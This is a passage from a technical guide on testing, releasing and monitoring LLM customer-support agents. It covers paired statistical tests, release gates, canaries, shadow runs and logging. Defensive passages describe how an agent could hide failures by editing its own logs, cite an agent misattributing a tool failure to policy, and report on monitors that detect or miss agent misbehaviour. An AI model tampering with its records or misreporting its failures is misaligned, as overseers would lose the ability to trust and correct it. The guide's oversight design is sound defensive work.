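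Lowering the model's temperature to reduce variation between runs changes the agent being tested, so Miller advises against it unless the agent will also run at that temperature in production. It also may not reduce the uncertainty. The agent might start to always pass a task it used to pass 60% of the time, and always fail one it used to pass 40% of the time. The variation would then be between tasks instead of within them, and repeating the tasks can't reduce it.

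Repetition is still essential for checking a surprising result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports that one configuration of a coding agent scored 0.054 points higher than another on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because it led by 0.300 on a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035, with a 95% interval that included zero. The lead on that task disappeared because it had come from one unusually low score.

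### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

The shop can avoid much of the uncertainty about task difficulty by giving the old and new versions the same tasks. Here are the results of running each version once on each of 200 tasks.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| **Old version fails** | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| **Total** | 170 | 30 | 200 |

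Comparing only the totals, 180 passes against 170, gives a p-value of 0.13. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one comparison in eight, so the shop could easily dismiss it.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the tasks where the two versions disagree. There are 18 of these. If neither version were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, would have a probability of 0.03. Because they want to detect deterioration, Kübler and colleagues count only splits against the new version, which halves the probability to 0.015.

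If 24 tasks had newly failed and 14 had newly passed, the scores would still be 180 and 170, but the p-value would be 0.14. To run this test, the shop therefore has to store the result of every task, not just the two overall scores.

The 18 changes are not alarming in themselves, because with a within-task variance of 0.05, two runs of the same version would disagree on about 2 × 0.05 × 200 = 20 tasks. The evidence of a deterioration is the uneven split between 14 new failures and 4 new passes, though some of those failures are probably bad luck. The engineers can check their set-up by comparing a version with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with samples from one model. If that comparison often shows a deterioration, something is wrong with the test.

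Pairing also reduces the number of tasks the shop needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the usual sample-size formula assumes independent samples, so it does not fit a paired design. If the versions disagree on 9% of tasks, detecting a five-point drop takes about 280 tasks instead of 680. With its 200 tasks and one trial each, the shop would detect that drop about two-thirds of the time.

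More trials help more when comparing two versions than when measuring a single score, because the difficulty of each task cancels out. With five trials of each task per version, the difference on one task has a variance from chance of 2 × 0.05/5 = 0.02. Across 200 tasks, the standard error of the average difference is √(0.02/200), or 1 point, so the margin is about 2 points either way. That margin applies to these 200 tasks and does not cover requests the shop forgot to include.

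Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues used the spread between identical runs on 500 coding tasks to calculate how many are needed. By their estimate, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each agent version, or 4,500 trials, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs, or 18,000 trials.

The more measures an engineer checks, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to have deteriorated by chance. With 20 independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's procedure. The procedure requires the smallest of *m* p-values to be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is not below its limit.

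### Testing with fewer trials

Bhardwaj uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which reduces the number of trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. A running score starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69, because a failure is twice as likely at an 80% success rate, and each success subtracts ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12. The test stops with a pass if the score falls to −2.25 and with a fail if it rises to 2.89. These limits give a 5% chance of rejecting an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and a 10% chance of accepting one that succeeds 80% of the time.

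Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 trials on average at either rate, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test. An agent that succeeds only half the time fails the test after about ten trials. Bhardwaj reports a larger saving, 78% of trials, but measured it with Bhardwaj's own tool.

The trials must come in random order, or a bad agent could pass because the first 20 tasks were easy. The stopping limits must also account for repeated checks. An engineer who checks an ordinary p-value after every ten trials, and stops the first time it falls below 0.05, will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

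Running only some of the tasks also saves money. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) used published results from ten agent benchmarks to compare 14 ways of choosing tasks. One method groups tasks by features such as software project and description length, then takes one from each group in turn. For a coding agent based on GPT-5.2 Codex, it selected 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by only 0.8 percentage points.

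That example is better than the typical result. Across 13 agents on the same benchmark, the method's median error was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for a random choice. A small suite is harder to shorten without losing accuracy. On a benchmark of 50 airline tasks, a random fifth of the tasks gave an error of about 11 points, and choosing by category gave an error of 13.

Choosing the tasks that a judge model rates as hard helps find failures. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the share of selected tasks that exposed a failure from 27.4% to 53.0%, but the selected tasks gave an estimate of the agent's success rate that was off by about 26 points. The shop could use hard tasks for the 40 it runs before a merge, to find faults early, and keep the full set for the release decision.

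Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping tasks whose result is unlikely to change, because these add cost but no evidence about which version is better. They consider small technical changes, such as storing a model's numbers with less precision, but a rewritten instruction can break a task that has passed every day for a year. The shop should keep such tasks and run them less often, perhaps only at night.

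Pass/fail results also discard most of what happened in a run. Bhardwaj condenses each trace into 14 numbers that describe tool use, length, errors, cost and so on, and compares the two versions' averages. In the experiments, this detected 86% of changes in behaviour, while pass/fail results detected none. But a change isn't necessarily a fault. An agent that started reading the policy before every refund would produce very different numbers and might be better. The shop can use this method to choose which traces to read, but shouldn't use it to block a release.

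### Writing the release gate

A release gate turns the test results into a decision. The shop should write down its limits before it sees any results, because an engineer who is eager to release may find reasons to accept a four-point drop. Jarmak recommends starting from the smallest difference that would change the decision. The refund agent's gate could look like this, with results from five trials of each version on the 200 tasks.

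| Measure | Rule | Result for the new version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refund requests before an identity check** | None in 1,000 trials | 0 | Pass |
| **Refunds on the wrong order** | None in 1,000 trials | 0 | Pass |
| **Regression tasks** | No task falls from five passes to two or fewer | 0 such tasks | Pass |
| **Overall success** | A drop of 3 points or more is ruled out | Drop of 0.5 points, margin 2 | Pass |
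| **Clear replies** | A drop of 5 points or more is ruled out | Drop of 4 points, margin 2 | Inconclusive |

Forbidden actions, such as paying a stranger, have an absolute limit of zero. A single confirmed case blocks the release because no improvement elsewhere makes up for it. Even if 1,000 trials produce no cases, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, so the shop also needs code that prevents these actions.

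Each measure also needs its own limit. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested deliberately faulty prompts in an application that handles support tickets. One faulty prompt raised the share of successful workflows by 0.03 and the score for sending tickets to the right place by 0.07, but lowered compliance with policy by 0.08. The paper's release gate blocked this prompt, while a gate with a single limit on workflow success would have let it through.

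The rule for overall success requires evidence that any drop is small. Many teams instead block a release only when the drop is statistically significant, so a worse version is more likely to pass if it is tested on fewer tasks. On 20 tasks, a fall from 18 passes to 16 gives a p-value of at least 0.5, so this check would not block the release. Jarmak warns that a test too weak to detect a difference does not show that the versions are equal.

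The gate therefore needs a third verdict, "inconclusive". In Bhardwaj's version, a pass allows deployment, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person. The drop in clear replies could be from 2 to 6 points. The shop could allow one extra round of trials, with the number fixed in advance, before somebody has to decide. Raising the total to ten trials per version would narrow the margin from 2 points to about 1.4.

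AWS recommends matching the review to the risk, so that low-risk changes need only automatic checks and high-risk ones also need review by an expert and a business owner. For example, a new greeting could be released once it passes the tests, while raising the guardrail's limit from $100 to $200 would also need approval from the person responsible for refunds, regardless of the test scores.

#### Unstable tests and reruns

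Tests that pass on some runs and fail on others are common with agents and often sound, although ordinary software teams treat such tests as defective. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran a mid-range model five times on each of 32 test cases. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 gave mixed results. Deleting those 16 would have removed half the benchmark, including the cases that show where the agent is unreliable.

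The usual remedy, rerunning a failed test until it passes, hides those failures. If the agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time, it has a 94% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Rerunning only the tasks that newly failed is also misleading, since some of them will recover by luck while nobody rechecks the lucky passes. The shop can avoid both errors with three rules:

- The number of trials is fixed in advance, and every valid trial counts.
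- A trial is invalid only if the test itself broke, for example because the sandbox crashed or the simulated customer left the script. The engineers rerun it and record the reason.
- If a task gives mixed results, an engineer reads its traces. A faulty task leaves the gate until a named person repairs it, by a set date. A sound one stays.

A forbidden action counts against the agent even if the trial is invalid, as when the agent pays out before the identity check and the sandbox crashes a minute later.

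The exact limits are a matter of judgement. Ge and colleagues find that controlled evaluations are common in research on building agents, but evidence from sustained operation is more limited. A three-point limit is only a starting value, which the shop should tighten if releases that pass keep causing complaints.

### Replacing the model

Switching to a new model puts the whole testing and release process to use at once. According to Anthropic, teams with a good set of tests can upgrade in days, while teams without one face weeks of testing. Anthropic gives no figures to support this, and it benefits from upgrades because it sells models, but the steps below show where the time goes.

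The engineers first change only the model, keeping the instructions, tools and judge the same. They rerun the old version alongside the new one, on the same tasks and machines, so any difference in the scores comes from the new model or from chance.

Release tests for a new model grade what it does and ignore its description of its own behaviour. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) gave three open-weight models the same persona, memory and rules, and tested their compliance 5,760 times in 12 regulated fields. Every model reported following the policy fully, but their decisions under pressure differed. Some replacements changed the agent's behaviour significantly and others did not, so one smooth upgrade doesn't guarantee that the next will go smoothly.

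In the shop's test, the new model raises overall success from 90% to 93%, with a margin of 2 points. But in 4 of 1,000 trials, it requests the refund before the customer has typed in the code, so the gate blocks the release despite the better score. All four trials involve impatient customers who insist they have already proved who they are.

The engineers change the harness so that the model receives the refund tool only after a successful identity check, instead of adding a firmer sentence to the instructions. Because the harness has changed, they rerun the whole comparison for another $200. This time there are no early requests, and the gain in overall success remains.

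#### Memory and conversations in progress

The new model also inherits records that the old one wrote. If the old model wrote "cust. verif. pend.", the new one may miss that the identity check is still open. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends treating an upgrade as a memory migration. A team should test the new model on the old store, fully rebuild the search indexes, and keep the original history where policy allows. When a fact goes missing, the team should find out whether the agent lost it in writing, retrieving or reading before choosing a fix.

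Old conversations can affect a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) tested what happens when one model continues from another's history. When Qwen3.5-27B inherited the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, its use of verification fell nearly to the smaller model's level. Histories from a stronger model generally improved a weaker one's performance. Tests that start every conversation from scratch would miss both effects, so the shop should include some tasks where the old model handles the conversation up to the identity check and the new one takes over.

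The engineers replace the judge last, as a separate change, so that they can tell which replacement affected the score. If the new judge is stricter on the stored traces, they restate the old scores.

### How gates stop working

A gate can keep reporting passes long after it has stopped protecting anyone, and one cause is saturation. Once the agent passes every solvable capability task, a better model will show no gain, and the shop may reject an upgrade that would have helped its customers. Anthropic notes that the problem begins before then, because when only the hardest tasks remain, a large improvement raises the score only slightly. The engineers can add harder tasks, such as a return that involves two orders and a gift card.

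Tuning to the tests is harder to notice because the scores improve. Suppose an engineer tries 20 wordings of the instructions on the same 50 tasks, once each, and keeps the best. Even if all 20 are equally good, the winner will score about 6 points above their true average by luck, given the within-task variance used earlier. Over months, the instructions may also accumulate sentences that help only with particular test customers. The shop should reserve about 50 tasks and run them only before a release. If the agent does much better on the familiar tasks than on these, the engineers have tuned it to the tests. Once they start fixing individual failures among the reserved tasks, they need new reserved tasks.

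Tasks also become outdated. AWS describes test sets that teams create once and never refresh, so the tests keep passing while real failures go undetected. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an agent can pass a task that expects a refund for a kettle delivered 20 days ago only by breaking the new policy. If each task is linked to the policy passage it relies on, the system can flag the task when someone edits that passage. This won't catch new kinds of request, so someone also has to compare the suite with recent support messages, perhaps once a month.

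Someone needs to be responsible for this upkeep. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found that it worked best for a dedicated team to own the testing infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run the tests. It also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks with help from a coding agent. At a small shop, one engineer could own the sandbox and the gate, and the head of customer support could own the tasks about refund policy. That engineer should track how often people override the gate. The review has become what AWS calls a rubber stamp if reviewers approve every inconclusive result within a minute.

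## Releasing gradually and testing in production

A new version of the refund agent has passed the release gate. It has a new model, and its harness offers the refund tool only after a successful identity check. No real customer has talked to it yet, and real customers may differ from the simulated ones in ways the engineers haven't noticed. Real and simulated customers differed at Nubank, a Brazilian bank with more than 100 million users. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations about card deliveries with real ones. Customers wrote at most 50 words in 89.0% of the real conversations, but in only 22.4% of the simulated ones. The simulation also replaced every tool that has side effects, so it could not test the bank's own systems, their delays or the records they keep.

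The shop can close this gap in stages, giving the new version more freedom at each one.

| Stage | What the new version does | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Shadow run** | Processes copies of live requests, with its actions withheld | Whether it decides differently on real requests |
| **Approval mode** | Serves a few customers, but a person approves each refund | Whether its refunds are right |
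| **Canary release** | Serves 5% of customers by itself | Whether it makes serious errors more often |
| **A/B test** | Serves half of the customers | Whether it serves them better |
| **Full use** | Serves everyone | Whether it still works as conditions change |

A new greeting can go straight to the canary. A new model that handles money should go through every stage.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the old version still serves the customer while the new one works on a copy of the request. The harness logs what the new version tries to do and blocks anything that would have an effect, such as refunds and replies. It also blocks the emailed identity code, since the customer would otherwise receive two. Memory writes are blocked too, because the old version could otherwise read them. Read-only tools such as the order lookup can run normally.

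Withholding actions makes the later steps less realistic. Suppose both versions look up the order for the cracked kettle and search the policy. The old version then asks for the identity code, while the new one asks whether the customer would prefer a replacement. The customer sees only the old version's question, so the new version receives a six-digit code in reply to its question about a replacement. Later it requests a refund, which the harness withholds. If it looks up the order again, it finds either no refund, although it requested one, or the refund that the old version paid. Either result could lead it to do something it would not do in real use.

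The engineers can stop grading at the first withheld action or the first question that the old version didn't ask. They can also restart the new version at every turn with the real conversation so far, and grade only its next step. Each input is then realistic, but the test doesn't show how the new version's earlier choices would affect its later steps. A third option is to have a model invent the missing tool results, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation. For the refund agent, restarting at every turn is probably the most useful. If the two versions request different amounts in 12 of a day's 700 refunds, an engineer can read all 12 conversations.

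*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested shadow runs on embodied agents, which act through a body such as a robot's. In each repetition of the experiment, the shadow runs exposed about 17 cases of drift from policy and 8 of unstable retrying that sandbox tests had missed. Sandbox tests caught none of the unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing. The counts don't apply to a support agent, which works in different conditions, but it also has to handle slow tools and overlapping requests.

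A shadow run can't show how customers respond to the new version's replies. To find that out, the engineers have to let it talk to customers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends choosing the next stage according to what the agent can do. An agent that only summarises documents may need only a canary. If an agent changes records, a shadow run or an approval step may be more suitable than letting it act by itself. At the shop, the new version could serve 50 customers a day while a member of staff approves every refund, including the small ones. Approving a refund takes perhaps a minute, and each rejection gives the engineers a labelled failure.

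### The canary

A canary release gives a new version to a small share of real users. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Nubank starts at 1% and then raises the share, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026).

The harness should assign customers at random and keep each customer on the same version. Both versions also have to run at the same time. If the shop compared this week's canary with last week's results, a holiday sale could make the new version look worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that requests can also change during the comparison period, so a result from one week may not hold in the next.

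Before the canary starts, the shop writes down the conditions for stopping it and who can stop it. One confirmed refund to the wrong person ends the canary immediately, and the engineer on call can stop it without asking permission. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* also recommends that the shop record the exact identifiers of both versions, the start and end times, the number of conversations, the measurements and alerts, the reason for any rollback, and what the shop did to repair any damage.

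Suppose the shop has 2,000 conversations a day and sends 100 of them to the new version. Staff check those 100 and another 100 from the old version, chosen at random, for serious errors such as a wrong refund or a false promise. If the old version makes a serious error in 1% of conversations and the new one in 3%, the number needed per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.02² ≈ 765,

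which takes almost eight days. With a 48-hour canary and 200 conversations per version, the shop would have only about a 30% chance of detecting that the error rate had tripled. A short canary is good at catching a version that crashes or fails every tenth customer, and poor at catching this one.

#### When eight days is too slow

Checking more of the old version's conversations helps only a little. If the shop checks 400 a day instead of 100, it still needs about 620 from the new version. Raising the canary to 20% of customers would cut the wait to two days, but the new version would reach four times as many customers a day while its error rate was still unknown.

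The sequential test from the previous section is faster. If the shop knows that the old version's rate is 1%, each serious error adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10 to the score, and each conversation without one subtracts ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.0204. With the same limits as before, the new version passes after 111 conversations without a serious error and fails after three serious errors in the first 22. The test takes about 200 conversations on average, or two days. The shop gets this speed by assuming that the old version's rate is still 1% this week.

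The team could also look for a larger difference. Distinguishing a 5% rate of serious errors from a 1% rate takes about 280 conversations per version, or three days. Or the team could measure a more frequent event that tends to precede serious errors, such as a refund request that the guardrail rejects, after checking that the two rates rise and fall together.

No canary release at this shop will detect errors much rarer than 1% quickly enough. For those errors, the shop has to rely on code that makes them impossible and on keeping human approval of the riskiest actions in place for longer.

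### A/B tests

The shop uses the canary to check whether the new version is safe enough to keep, and an A/B test, with half of the customers on each version, to check whether it is better than the old one. Detecting a fall in reopened tickets from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 conversations per version. At 1,000 conversations a day per version, that is just over three days, but a full week is wiser because weekend customers may want different things.

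Nubank's tests were much larger. Alcobaça and colleagues report a comparison between an agent for managing bank cards and the narrower one it replaced. With the new agent, the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher, based on about 27,800 observations. A satisfaction score, the share of enthusiastic customers minus the share of unhappy ones, was 36.69 points higher, based on about 2,000 observations. Both gains are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the agents differed in scope, prompts and tools, so the test shows that the new agent worked better overall, but not which differences were responsible.

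In a second test, Nubank kept the agent but replaced its model with an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. The share of sessions finished without human help rose by 8.82 points. Satisfaction showed no significant change, but its 95% interval ran from a loss of 3.97 points to a gain of 1.55, so a small loss remains possible. A shop that would not accept a three-point loss should set that limit before the test, as it did in the release gate.

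It also needs both measures. Gupta and colleagues note that a team can usually raise satisfaction by handing difficult cases to people, because the agent then keeps only the easy ones. The refund agent could get better ratings the same way while taking up more of the shop's staff time.

Live tests of this size are slow, so it matters whether tests before release pick the right candidates. Gupta and colleagues compared ten versions of a card-delivery agent with a simpler baseline. The two versions whose failure rates fell most in tests, by about 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gain in satisfaction, 37 points. A version that barely improved in tests had almost no gain in satisfaction. The team had used the test scores to drop unpromising versions, so the comparison can't show whether any of the dropped versions would have done well with customers.

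### Rollback and conversations in progress

If the canary fails, the shop returns to the old version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) argues for restoring the whole configuration. If the engineers restored the old model but kept the new tool descriptions and search index, they would be running an untested combination.

AWS warns against writing down a rollback procedure and never practising it. Teams that do this discover during an incident that a permission is missing or that the old prompt no longer matches the tools. The shop can practise by rolling back a healthy release on a quiet morning and timing how long the rollback takes.

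Rolling back the software doesn't reverse payments it has already made. If the canary paid 14 wrong refunds before it stopped, staff have to find them in the traces, decide which to recover, and pay the difference to any customers who received too little. The engineers should also check the notes that the new version saved in memory, because the old version will read them.

Even a successful release can break conversations already under way, such as when a customer is waiting for an identity code as engineers install the new version. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes this problem for research agents that run almost continuously. Anthropic keeps the old and new versions running together and gradually moves traffic to the new one, which it calls a rainbow deployment.

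At the shop, the harness would record the version when a conversation starts and use that version until the conversation ends. Both versions use the same database, so the engineers can't rename the "price" field until the last conversation on the old version has finished. They also need a time limit, perhaps 24 hours, after which a person takes over any conversation still open. If the old version has a dangerous fault, they should stop its conversations at once and pass them to staff.

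### What to watch

Once the new version serves everyone, the shop has no other version to compare it with, so it has to watch for changes over time, both in the agent's parts and in the agent as a whole.

| Signal | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| **Component: tool errors** | The database is failing, or the model has begun to send bad arguments. |
| **Component: retrieval misses**, such as searches that return nothing or that the model has to reword | A new policy passage is missing from the index. |
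| **Component: guardrail blocks** | A rise may come from fraud or a confused model. A fall to zero may mean that the guardrail has stopped running. |
| **Component: latency** | The model's provider is slow, or the agent is taking more steps. |
| **System: verified outcomes**, where a payment record confirms the announced refund | A fall means more false assurances to customers. |
| **System: tickets reopened within a week** | Customers did not get what they needed. |
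| **System: reversals**, where staff cancel or correct a refund | The agent is paying wrong amounts or wrong people. |
| **System: handovers to people** | A rise may mean that the agent is stuck. A fall may mean that it handles cases it should pass on. |

Component metrics and whole-agent outcomes are most informative together. If lookup errors double but verified outcomes hold steady, the retries are working and the repair can wait until morning. A doubling of reopened tickets while every component looks normal may mean that the model is misreading requests or that customers have started asking for something new.

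An alert needs a limit that ordinary variation seldom crosses. With 2,000 lookups a day and a normal error rate of 1%, the shop expects 20 errors, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4.4. An alert at 34 errors or more would go off by chance about once a year. Twenty such signals would together cause a false alarm every few weeks, which a small team can handle. Setting each limit at 27 would cause several false alarms a week, and people would soon ignore them.

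### Recording what happened

An alert is of little use if the engineers can't find out what the agent did. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum that a trace should hold. It should identify the run, an anonymised user, and the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools and policy. It should also record every tool call with its arguments, permission checks, output and errors, as well as the decisions of any safety checks and every approval or takeover by a person. For the refund agent, the engineers should add the payment system's reference number, so that a program can match each trace with the payment record.

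Different tools have recorded these things under different names. OpenTelemetry, an open project for recording what software does, is standardising the names. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation and includes its start and end times. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives fixed names to operations such as running an agent (`invoke_agent`), calling a tool (`execute_tool`) and searching a data source (`retrieval`). It also names the fields for the agent's version, the conversation, the type of error and the number of tokens.

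One field records the model that the agent requested, and another records the model that responded. In the convention's examples, a request for `gpt-4` gets a response from `gpt-4-0613`. The shop can watch the second field to notice when a provider starts serving a different model under a general name.

The standard is still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41 and notes that they were still in "Development" status in May 2026. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that the conventions now have their own repository, with the same status. The shop can still adopt the names, but it should keep them in one place in its code and record which release it follows, or its dashboards may go blank after an update.

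#### Private data

A full trace of the kettle conversation contains a name, an email address, an order history and perhaps a complaint about something personal. OpenTelemetry records message contents and instructions only if a team chooses to. Nubank masks sensitive fields in its logs, limits who can see them and for how long, and audits access. Anthropic monitors its research agents' decisions and patterns of interaction without reading individual conversations, and reports that this was enough to find the causes of failures.

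The structured fields won't be enough to explain every failure. For example, an engineer needs the customer's words to see that the agent misread "the smaller one". The shop could keep the structured fields for a year and the masked text for 30 days, and let engineers open a conversation only if they state a reason. Identity codes should never enter the log.

#### Keeping the logs out of the agent's reach

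An agent that can edit its own log can hide a failure, either deliberately or by accident while tidying up files. If it can read the log, it may find other customers' data or the answers to its tests. The tools and the harness should write the log and send it to a separate service that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. None of the agent's tools should hold a password for that service.

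The shop also needs to notice refunds missing from the traces. Every night a program can compare the number of refunds the payment provider made that day with the number in the traces. If the provider has 702 and the traces have 699, three refunds went out without a record, and someone should look into them the same day.

### Scoring live conversations without known answers

Live requests come without a prepared answer, so the shop has to score a sample of conversations to estimate how often the agent fails. A judge model scores most of the sample, and people score some of it.

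The shop needs two samples of conversations. A random sample of, say, 150 a day gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Reviewers can find more failures for the same effort in a targeted sample of conversations with a tool error, a long delay, a large refund or an angry customer. The shop must keep the two samples separate because the targeted one, like a set of test tasks chosen for being hard, can't give the overall failure rate.

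Even the random sample gives the wrong rate if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose that, on conversations labelled by people, the judge catches 80% of the failures and clears 95% of the good runs. If *p* is the true failure rate, the share that the judge flags is

flagged = 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), so *p* = (flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05).

If the judge flags 8% of live conversations, the true failure rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Out of 1,000 conversations, 40 fail and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 good ones, so 48 of its 80 flags are false alarms. Most flags were also false alarms for the guardrail that screened messages for fraud.

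The raw figure can also understate how much a problem has grown. If the flagged share rises from 8% to 11%, the correction shows that the true rate has doubled from 4% to 8%.

With 1,000 conversations, though, sampling error alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 2 points either way. The estimate also depends on how often the judge clears good runs. If it clears only 93% of them, and still flags 8% of all runs, the true share of bad runs is 1.4%. To measure the judge's clearance rate to within a point, the shop would need about 1,800 labelled good runs. It also has to measure the judge's errors on recent live conversations, because a judge that was accurate on tidy test cases may make more mistakes when customers are curt.

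Real judges can be less accurate than this one. Gupta and colleagues tuned judges for four checks on Nubank's card-delivery agent, and on separate test data the judges agreed with the experts' labels 73% to 89% of the time. The 89% came from a test set of about 27 conversations, where always giving the more common verdict would have scored 78%. These accuracy figures also combine missed failures and false alarms, but the correction requires a separate rate for each. The judges used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, old model, so a current one may do better.

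People should therefore keep reading some of the conversations that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not misses. Later events can also show whether the judge was right. When a bank disputes a payment three weeks later, for example, the shop can look up the judge's verdict on that conversation and add the conversation to the labelled set.

### From an alert to a verified fix

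Suppose the shop begins to sell gift cards in November. Nobody has changed the agent, so there is no new version to roll back.

1. On Monday, an alert reports that reopened tickets have risen from 2% to 3%. An engineer sorts them by payment method and finds that 30% of refunds on orders partly paid with a gift card have come back.
2. The engineer sends all refunds on such orders to a person. This takes ten minutes and stops the harm before anyone knows the cause.
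3. The traces show that the agent refunds the whole amount to the bank card. Replaying a few of them, with the methods described earlier for finding the cause of a failure, shows that the order lookup never mentions the gift card.
4. A search of the traces finds 63 affected customers. Staff correct their refunds without waiting for complaints.
5. The engineers copy one of the conversations into the test suite with invented personal details. The current agent fails it in ten trials out of ten. They add an order paid entirely by gift card and one paid entirely by bank card, which should work as before.
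6. They add the payment method to the lookup's output. The new tests pass, and so does the rest of the release gate.
7. The fix goes out as a canary, and the harness stops sending these refunds to staff for the customers in it. If the fault were still there, ten such orders in a row would stay closed only 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). After a week without a reopened ticket, everyone gets the new version.

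Teams in a hurry leave out the fifth step. Without a test that failed before the fix, they can't be sure they fixed the right thing, and a new lookup tool could bring the fault back next year.

Software can help choose which live conversations to turn into tests. *How to build a trust platform for your agent* (Grafana Labs, 2026) describes how the company's product collects live conversations with low scores. A person or an agent then annotates them and adds them to a test suite. Grafana Labs sells this product and gives no figures for how many faults the method prevented. Anthropic recommends starting with tests for the failures that hurt users most.

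### How well monitoring works in practice

Published evidence covers separate pieces of this loop. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects misbehaviour by coding agents and adds guidance to the run. Its developers tested it for 15 days on live traffic, with runs split evenly between two groups. The agent recovered in 90.93% of runs where the system intervened once.

That figure comes only from runs where the system intervened, so it doesn't show how many agents would have recovered anyway. Ge and colleagues add that they used a judge model to decide whether an agent had recovered, based on the 15 steps after the intervention. An agent could therefore count as recovered and still deliver the wrong result.

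Ge and colleagues also describe AgentEval, a tool that 18 engineers used for four months during development. It raised 23 alerts about possible regressions. Eight were genuine, 12 were borderline and three were false, and the team made 14 configuration changes because of its findings. That rate of false alarms is tolerable, but the count covers only alerts, so the number of regressions the tool missed is unknown.

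Another monitor is meant to detect agents that blame a policy when a tool has failed. It raised no false alarms on the runs that Ge and colleagues discuss, but it missed the only real case because the agent had written about its abilities rather than a policy. A separate monitor recorded events for about ten weeks, but its trial on real traces had only 15 production tasks and no labels, so the trial could not show whether it would detect a change in behaviour.

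Published accounts that follow a live problem through to a redesign and a measured improvement are rarer still. Of the 54 contributions on maintenance in the survey by Ge and colleagues, nine had evidence from production use, observation over time or independent replication. Ge and colleagues conclude that evidence linking a diagnosis to a validated fix and lasting improvement "remains fragmented". Nubank comes close, with tests before release, gradual rollout and live results for five agents, but its published results don't follow any one problem all the way through. Firms may do this every week without publishing it, so the gap in the literature limits what outsiders can learn but is weak evidence of what teams do.

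The shop can estimate with little effort what share of failures its monitors catch. If people reading a random sample find 20 failures in a quarter and the monitors had already flagged 12 of them, the monitors catch about 60%. This estimate is useful but rough, because with only 20 failures the true figure could be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

### Customers as testers

Customers report problems that no engineer thought of, but Anthropic calls their feedback sparse and self-selected. It over-represents severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. Suppose 10% of customers are unhappy, and 15% of those fill in the survey, compared with 5% of the rest. A quarter of the replies will then come from unhappy customers. The shop can still use the survey to compare two versions, as long as both have the same effect on who replies. The comparison won't be valid if, for example, one version closes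 the chat before the survey appears.

Live tests also raise a question of fairness, because customers who want a $64 refund for a kettle haven't volunteered for an experiment. The best argument for a canary is that a full release exposes more people. If the new version's rate of serious errors is 3% instead of 1%, an eight-day canary with 100 customers a day causes about 16 extra errors, while releasing it to all 2,000 customers a day would cause about 320 over the same period. This justifies a canary when the shop has good reason to think the new version is at least as good as the old one, but not when the shop knows the version has a fault and wants to find out how much it bothers customers.

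A team should limit testing in production more strictly when the stakes are higher. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which deals with clinical and research software, recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses, so that the team can measure accuracy without putting patients at risk. Where the software directly influences what users do, the paper allows limited rollouts with careful monitoring and stopping rules fixed in advance. By that standard, the shop can A/B test the wording of replies but not the identity check.

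The shop should tell customers that they are talking to an AI agent and that the shop tests changes to it, and give them an easy way to reach a person. If a test causes a customer a loss, the shop should correct it without waiting to be asked. It should also check the results for each group of customers separately, since the simulated-customer study found that an agent served speakers of one dialect worse than speakers of another. The average over all customers can improve while one group gets worse service, and a random canary of 800 conversations may include only a few dozen people from that group.

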